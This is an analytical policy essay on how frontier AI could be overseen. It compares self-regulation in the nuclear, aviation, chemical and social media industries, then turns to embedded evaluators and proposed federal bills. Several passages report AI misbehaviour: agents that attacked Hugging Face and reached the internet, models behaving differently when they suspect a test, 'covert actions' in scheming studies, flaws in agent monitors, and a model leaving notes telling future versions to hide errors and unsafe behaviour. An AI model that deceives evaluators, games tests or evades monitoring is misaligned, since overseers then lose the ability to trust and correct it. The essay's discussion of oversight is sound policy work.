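The federal part of this system is now shrinking. In March 2026 the NRC adopted a new inspection programme that, together with other recent and proposed changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by citing the industry's long record of good performance. In Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency*, an NRC employee said federal inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".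 The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but said inspectors could miss some problems as a result.

New companies may also challenge INPO's authority. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC officials, one of whom said that some reactor start-ups disdained INPO and were unwilling to join it. Peer pressure depends on companies wanting their peers' respect, and AI also has many new companies.

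### Boeing's employees as federal inspectors

In its 2011 report, the oil spill commission also praised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for relying on engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing to approve technical data on its behalf. The commission called this a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. It had grounds for optimism, because major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to about four or five by 1991, even though airlines flew at least ten times as much as in 1955.

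Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

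Much of the trouble arose because the "authorized representatives" who checked Boeing's designs for the FAA were Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of them said they had at times felt undue pressure from management, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing's 'Culture Of Concealment' Led To 737 Max Crashes, Congressional Report Says*. One representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft without a required cockpit alert but did not tell the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reported that another raised concerns inside the company in 2016, but that these never reached the FAA or led to adequate design changes.

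Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers sometimes overruled objections from the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing was under pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule because it was competing with Airbus. The profit motive that Schiff described therefore influenced the regulator's decisions as well as the company's.

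The checks that failed on the Boeing 737 MAX were largely ones that the FAA had left to Boeing or dropped at Boeing's request. Congress had expanded the practice of delegating checks to company employees several times. The case therefore supports Schiff's distrust of self-policing, but it also shows that a law can leave much of it in place. An opponent of federal oversight could fairly cite the case too, since Boeing worked under one of the strictest regulatory systems in the world.

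A federal AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, because the companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and pay them far more than a government can. Schiff's monitors could end up like Boeing's representatives if the AI companies paid them or could block their reports.

### Social media

Schiff himself compares AI with social media. In March he said that if Congress moved as slowly as it had on social media, "we will never, it feels like, regulate AI", according to his office.

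Congress has passed a few narrow laws but has not imposed a general duty to make platforms safe. In 2018 it removed some of the platforms' Section 230 protection in cases of sex trafficking, and in 2025 it required them to take down intimate images posted without consent. It came closest to a general duty in July 2024, when the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it before the session ended. For most of their history, the platforms have therefore decided for themselves how to design their products and how much to tell the public about the harm.

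Courts began to hold social media companies accountable in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about safety and failed to protect children. In the same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case tied to more than 2,000 other lawsuits. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the plaintiffs avoided the platforms' usual legal protection by treating social media as a harmful product rather than as speech. In the second phase of the New Mexico case, the judge could order changes to Meta's products and appoint a child safety monitor.

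These verdicts concern particular plaintiffs and one state's law, and they do not settle the scientific dispute about how much social media harms children in general. They are more relevant to whether the companies' safety assurances can be trusted. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both signed the White House accord. A jury has found that Meta misled the public about the safety of one product, so its assurances about another deserve independent checking.

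Like the lawsuits against OpenAI, these cases came only after the harm, and the verdicts came three decades after Section 230 became law. Damages can compensate families for a slow injury to individual children, but they are much less useful against the catastrophes that worry Schiff, which could kill the people entitled to sue and bankrupt the company responsible.

### What separated success from failure

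The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists features that King has found in successful programmes: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. The histories of the four industries suggest five conditions for effective self-regulation, which the table compares with the position in frontier AI.

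| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear power | 737 MAX | Social media | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, dismissals, shutdown | Grounding, after the second crash | Few before 2026 | None in the accord |
| Independent inspection | None required | Peers and federal inspectors | Partly by Boeing's own staff | No general requirement | Auditors chosen by the companies |
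| Publication | Emissions, by law | No, but INPO tells the NRC of serious problems | Key facts withheld from the FAA | Mostly up to the companies | Not required by the accord |
| Regulator able to step in | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | Yes, but deferential | No dedicated one | No dedicated federal one |
| Companies suffer from each other's accidents | Through reputation | Through reputation and shared liability | Partly | Little | Uncertain |

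Nuclear power has the best record and meets four of the conditions, so its history cannot show which of them matters most. Responsible Care's later experience suggests that outside inspection alone is not enough. Nuclear power does not meet the publication condition, but publication seems to matter less when a regulator learns of serious problems and can act on them. The accord requires neither publication nor a report to a regulator.

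Publication also shows whether self-policing works. Without a law requiring factories to report their emissions, King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care had disappointed. There is no comparable federal record of AI incidents, so a similar study of AI would be impossible.

Voluntary supervision without a regulator to back it has also failed in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their exposure to falling house prices. The oil spill commission drew on this case when it concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

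AI companies share some interest in avoiding accidents, since a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But customers who leave an AI company after a disaster will probably go to a rival. Nuclear utilities had much less to gain from each other's accidents because, as King and Lenox noted, regulation limited economic competition between them. AI companies would also hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect them, since the engineers would see the methods on which the companies compete.

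Congress could create a stronger shared interest by making every frontier developer pay part of the damages for a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as nuclear operators do. In the two-company game, this rule would give a careful company a reason to stop a careless one. But it would also make careful companies pay for others' mistakes, and a small developer might be unable to pay its share.

A self-regulatory body can also weaken the shared interest that led companies to create it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry set up its own programme. If the public treats membership as proof of safety, members have less to fear from another member's carelessness. The accord could have the same effect on AI companies, whether or not it makes their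 models safer.

### Faster change and unsettled measures

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on speed. Utilities run a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites, so an inspection every two years can keep up with them. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Inspections every two years would miss several generations of models. INPO also needed nine years to prove its authority, and AI companies may not have that long before their models become far more dangerous.

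Nuclear inspectors can also check whether a valve closes or a pump works and measure how much radiation workers receive. AI has no equally settled measures of safety. The British government's test and OpenAI's own test ranked the same models in opposite orders, so an AI executive who received a bad grade on one could cite a better grade on the other. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being inspected.

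These differences make it risky to copy INPO, and also risky for Congress to write today's safety tests into a statute. Detailed rules could quickly become obsolete, and companies could satisfy them without making their models much safer, much as chemical companies joined Responsible Care without cutting their pollution any faster than non-members. A law would be less risky where good practice is already clear, as it is for isolating hacking tests, monitoring agents and guarding model weights.

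## Independent monitors inside AI companies

Schiff wants the law to require "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, who would see which tests the staff run and what the results are. A statute cannot list every test that a future model should pass, but it can give monitors this access. The day before Schiff's September post, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

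An embedded monitor has continuing access, whereas the external auditor in the White House accord might visit only once. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

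### From appointment to remedy

In voluntary arrangements, the company chooses its monitor, but funding sources vary. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although companies give it free use of their models. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

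Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could easily survive losing the contract, but its evaluation team might not. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

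The monitor also needs access to the company's models. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, but a monitor who saw only models bound for release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further by examining companies' most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them.

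Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, can show when a bad habit appeared. Logs of internal use show what agents do in real work. Incident logs show what employees noticed and whether they acted on it, and interviews bring out what nobody wrote down. In late May, a monitor reading OpenAI's incident logs might have asked why testing continued after a team had seen an agent reach the internet, if the team had logged it.

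Monitors can report their findings to the company's board, the government or the public. The accord's auditor reports to the board. The voluntary monitors also publish redacted reports, but no federal agency has a legal right to the full versions.

A voluntary monitor that finds a problem can publish its findings and try to persuade the company to act, but the company decides what to do. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the software that monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators could not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production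 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which a monitor with legal backing could insist on doing.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It generally tries to share those details when a question depends on them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

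Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

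METR had already used deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published two reports on 5 November, after about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that this study was separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reported.

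The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These criticisms appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when bad news could have been very expensive. Evidently, a voluntary evaluator can publish conclusions that are unwelcome to its host.

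However, outsiders cannot easily check those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, given what competition already does to safety, but a government official bound to secrecy could read it without revealing it to them.

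### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the accord.

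METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a contractor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports these terms and quotes the announcements at length.

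Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its staff will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that tough tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried to undermine their developers in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

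| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
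| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Answer to a redaction | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how it limits the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR has asked developers in general to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

At OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps office rumours out of a public report, but it weakens interviews on undocumented matters, where they are most useful.

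Critics said that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to employees' Slack conversations. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi raised what is probably the more serious objection, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had named such checks as one purpose of embedded evaluators.

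thezvi also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, they may make other employees cautious about talking to an assessor.

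Both companies can legally end the scrutiny whenever they like. OpenAI's pilots expire on their own, so it would only have to decline to sign new ones. Anthropic would have to withdraw METR's access, which would attract more attention. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it is unpaid.

### Bank examiners and their powers

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public in time. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

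The biggest difference is legal power. Federal examiners have a statutory right to inspect a national bank, and they can question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice or remove its managers. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR has only the access that Anthropic grants, and it can put pressure on the company only through the publicity that its reports attract.

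National banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees that the regulator sets. This suggests that company funding is less of a problem than company control. If AI companies paid a compulsory fee to a fund that chose the monitors, no company could reward a lenient monitor or remove a strict one.

In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, while large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice.

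METR publishes its conclusions, which is one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. Legal powers also help only if supervisors use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to define who counts as independent. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

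AB 1405 sets up a public registry and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state designate some organisations as independent verifiers, a higher, voluntary credential for auditors.

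According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not judge its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. These rules would probably stop Goodfire from auditing a training run it had helped OpenAI debug. It is less clear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would count as a disqualifying interest.

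Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, although doing so can reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. Illinois went further in July, passing a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Annual audits would still leave months without outside monitoring.

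Newsom moved closer to Schiff's idea on 18 September with an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of stationing the state's verifiers at frontier companies. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some force, since a company might have to satisfy several states' auditors, but it also supports the case for the federal standard Schiff wants.

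### Models that suspect a test

Even a fully independent monitor has to work out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, according to UA.News. In 96 percent of its alignment tests, a hypothetical model might consider the possibility that it is being tested.

The 96 percent figure would not show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious, that it had anything to hide, or that it can tell a test from real work. The last depends on how often it is suspicious in ordinary use. If it is also suspicious in 96 percent of real tasks, the suspicion is just a habit. If it is suspicious in only 5 percent, suspicion is about 19 times as common in tests, and a model inclined to misbehave could use its suspicion to judge when it could get away with it.

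Such frequent suspicion would, however, limit what a clean test result can prove. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests on this model and see no misbehaviour. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test, only the 40 tests in which it showed no suspicion are informative, and the limit rises to about 7 percent. Even those 40 may be misleading, because a model might suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

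The same difficulty affects attempts to fix a model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with Apollo, counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the results, so some of the improvement could be limited to situations the models recognise as tests.

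This makes embedded monitors more useful than outside testers, because the monitors can also read the records of real work. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in internal use, someone with access to both might notice. But records can also mislead. UA.News reported that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during its training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Much of Apollo's other evidence therefore depends on its fourth claim, that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

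### What a legal duty would change

A law could cover companies that never volunteered, including large developers that did not sign the accord. It could require monitors to check whether a company keeps its own commitments, a task that OpenAI's four agreements do not include. It could also protect employees who speak to monitors and give an agency the unredacted report. A voluntary monitor is most at risk after a bad finding, and a law could stop the company from ending the arrangement at that point.

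A company that opens its systems to independent monitors risks exposing its secrets and has to spend staff time. A common requirement would place the same burdens on its American rivals.

Requiring independent monitors would not create more people able to do the work. METR already evaluates for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies compete for the same experts. If a law suddenly increased demand for monitors, or for "licensed assessors" as the proposed FRONTIER Act calls them, the jobs could go to consultants who know how to audit paperwork but not how to investigate a model. Certification did little to improve the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

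Monitors are also a security risk, because anyone who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. A law that gave monitors more access would also have to set security standards for them.

Congress would also have to decide whose judgement counts. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same private evidence about the July models and disagreed over whether the models might have crossed a warning threshold. Under the voluntary system, Anthropic's judgement prevails. A law that gave METR's judgement the same weight would let a private nonprofit slow down a company over a plausible concern. If an agency decided instead, it would need its own experts and a rule for what happens to the model while they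 decide.

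## What the federal bills would require

Members of Congress have proposed several forms of federal oversight for frontier AI. Schiff endorsed none of their bills in his October remarks, and he is not an original sponsor of the two that come closest to his idea. Six members of the House introduced one of these, the FRONTIER Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the other with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The bill Schiff is leading with Senator Banks covers sharing information about threats.

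The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to requiring "protocols and monitors." Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. The bill sorts frontier developers into tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

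| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; regularly summarise the risks of internal use for the Commerce Department |
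| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

A company has to meet both figures to enter a tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The sponsors' June draft had a single threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and would have missed that laboratory too.

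Regulation can entrench the biggest companies, because they spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. The sponsors address this by dividing developers into tiers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, Jay Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise asks Congress to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups and not to lock today's industry structure into law. The bill does fairly well on this point. A small developer would mainly have to describe its models and report serious incidents. A company entering the top tier could have only 90 days to find an assessor, but by then it would have $5 billion in revenue to pay for one.

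The computing threshold is a bigger weakness. Commerce may raise it but may not lower it, even though the bill tells the department to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the power needed halved every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁶ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

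### Frameworks and audits

Companies already publish safety frameworks, but the FRONTIER Act would legally require large developers to follow theirs. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, including for how a company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to use a model internally, and protects model weights. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could sue to collect it.

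A company could still weaken its framework if it kept to the minimum requirements and published a justification within 30 days. The duty's value therefore depends heavily on how strict Commerce makes those requirements.

An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass. The auditor and the company could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

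The licensed assessor (an "independent verification organization" in the bill) would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill sets no ceiling on the risk, so a model with a real chance of causing mass casualties could pass if the assessor expected enough benefit from it. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count, and two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

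### The assessors

In most other respects the assessor resembles the monitor Schiff described. A top-tier developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request. The review would include models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a bad finding before the government saw it.

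The company would still choose its assessor, as it chooses its auditor under the accord. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about the accord, Desai (2026) asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and has a commercial interest in the answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would oversee assessors through licensing. Applicants would have to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. An assessor would lose its licence if that independence lapsed, or if models it had approved proved unacceptably risky and it had not warned of the fault.

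The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether assessors remained independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this as a sign that the drafters remembered the lessons of finance. But the bill itself does not stop a company from replacing a strict assessor with a lenient one, so the Commerce Department would have to add a rule against this.

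Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one lawsuit could ruin them. But a merely careless assessor would risk little more than losing its licence.

The bill partly addresses the shortage of qualified assessors by delaying the duty to hire one until a year after Commerce first licenses an assessor with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. But one small firm with room for one client would start the one-year period for every existing top-tier developer. Assessors could also subcontract to specialists, which should ease the shortage.

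Demand for assessors would also be modest at first. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so even 30 assessors at each would total only 150 people. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch.

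Private assessment would start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it took all 180 and licensed an assessor the next day, the largest developers could wait until about 18 months after the law's enactment to hire one. The accord's signatories promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so those auditors will start sooner, but they will have far weaker rights.

### Who could stop a model

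The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

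A first order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order could run for 90 days at a time. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience could lead to ten years in prison. Schiff's September post implied that someone should be able to slow a company down, but the bill goes further on this than anything he has spelled out.

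But the threshold is very high. As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. An order is meant to prevent future harm, so the Secretary could have argued that the next attack might be much worse, but it would have been hard to show that such an attack was imminent.

Nobody could force the Secretary to act. The president can fire the Secretary at will, and the current president has called the safety warnings a hoax. The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. State attorneys general could sue over a missing report or a refusal of access, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

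The bill would also restrain the government by allowing federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticised the present arrangement as "ad hoc governance" run from the White House. Anthropic halted access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The new rule might prevent a repeat, but only if officials were acting in substantial part because of imminent catastrophic risk.

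Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers in October. The News International noted that the company would be subject to the rules it wrote. The draft uses similar thresholds for deaths and damage, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. This would protect companies from a vindictive administration, but it would also delay action against an agent already loose on the internet. Evaluators from a Commerce registry would have to warn the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent threat.

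The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Without one, a company could not carry out a shutdown order. No developer can shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, so the important check for those models is the one before release.

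### Review before release

The FRONTIER Act requires no such check by the government. A developer could publish its report and release the model on the same day. A White House executive order already lets companies voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

Senator Warner's July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. But the NSA could only offer guidance. The company would need no approval and would not have to fix what the tests found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

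Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with Schatz and Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and lengthen the period of access before release to 45 days. It would also set two deadlines for incident reports, 30 days and 72 hours, with the shorter one presumably for more serious cases.

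*Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner, discussing the July package, defended testing before release by comparing it with safety standards for drugs and cars. The comparison does not fit the July bill well, because an AI company could sell a model that had failed every NSA test, while a drug company cannot sell a new drug that regulators have rejected. In an interview in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Hawaii senator Schatz urged Congress to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

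Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory audits before release on 7 October, the day before Schiff spoke. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. No company could release such a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would instead measure a company against a document the company wrote itself.

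Cantwell's framework is an outline rather than a bill. It leaves the hardest work, setting the standards for audits, to NIST, and the audits would be only as good as those standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell also wants an emergency channel to China for serious AI incidents, like the Cold War hotline to Moscow. None of the other proposals here does as much about the global side of the race that worried Schiff.

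Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bipartisan bill. Negotiators wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, so it can cover dangers that no rule-writer foresaw, but a company may not learn what counted as reasonable until something has gone wrong. WLRN described the draft as a revived bill. In 2023, Thune and Klobuchar had proposed letting developers of the highest-risk systems certify their own compliance with federal standards. A federal power to block models would rely much less on self-policing.

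The main practical objection to requiring evaluation before release is delay. OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in about two months. A 45-day wait would have taken up most of that time, and the company might have changed the model while examiners were still testing it. As a compromise, OpenAI's blueprint would require the government to evaluate each model but let the company release it if the evaluation is late. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that such a requirement depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time, and that even then the evaluator could not block a release.

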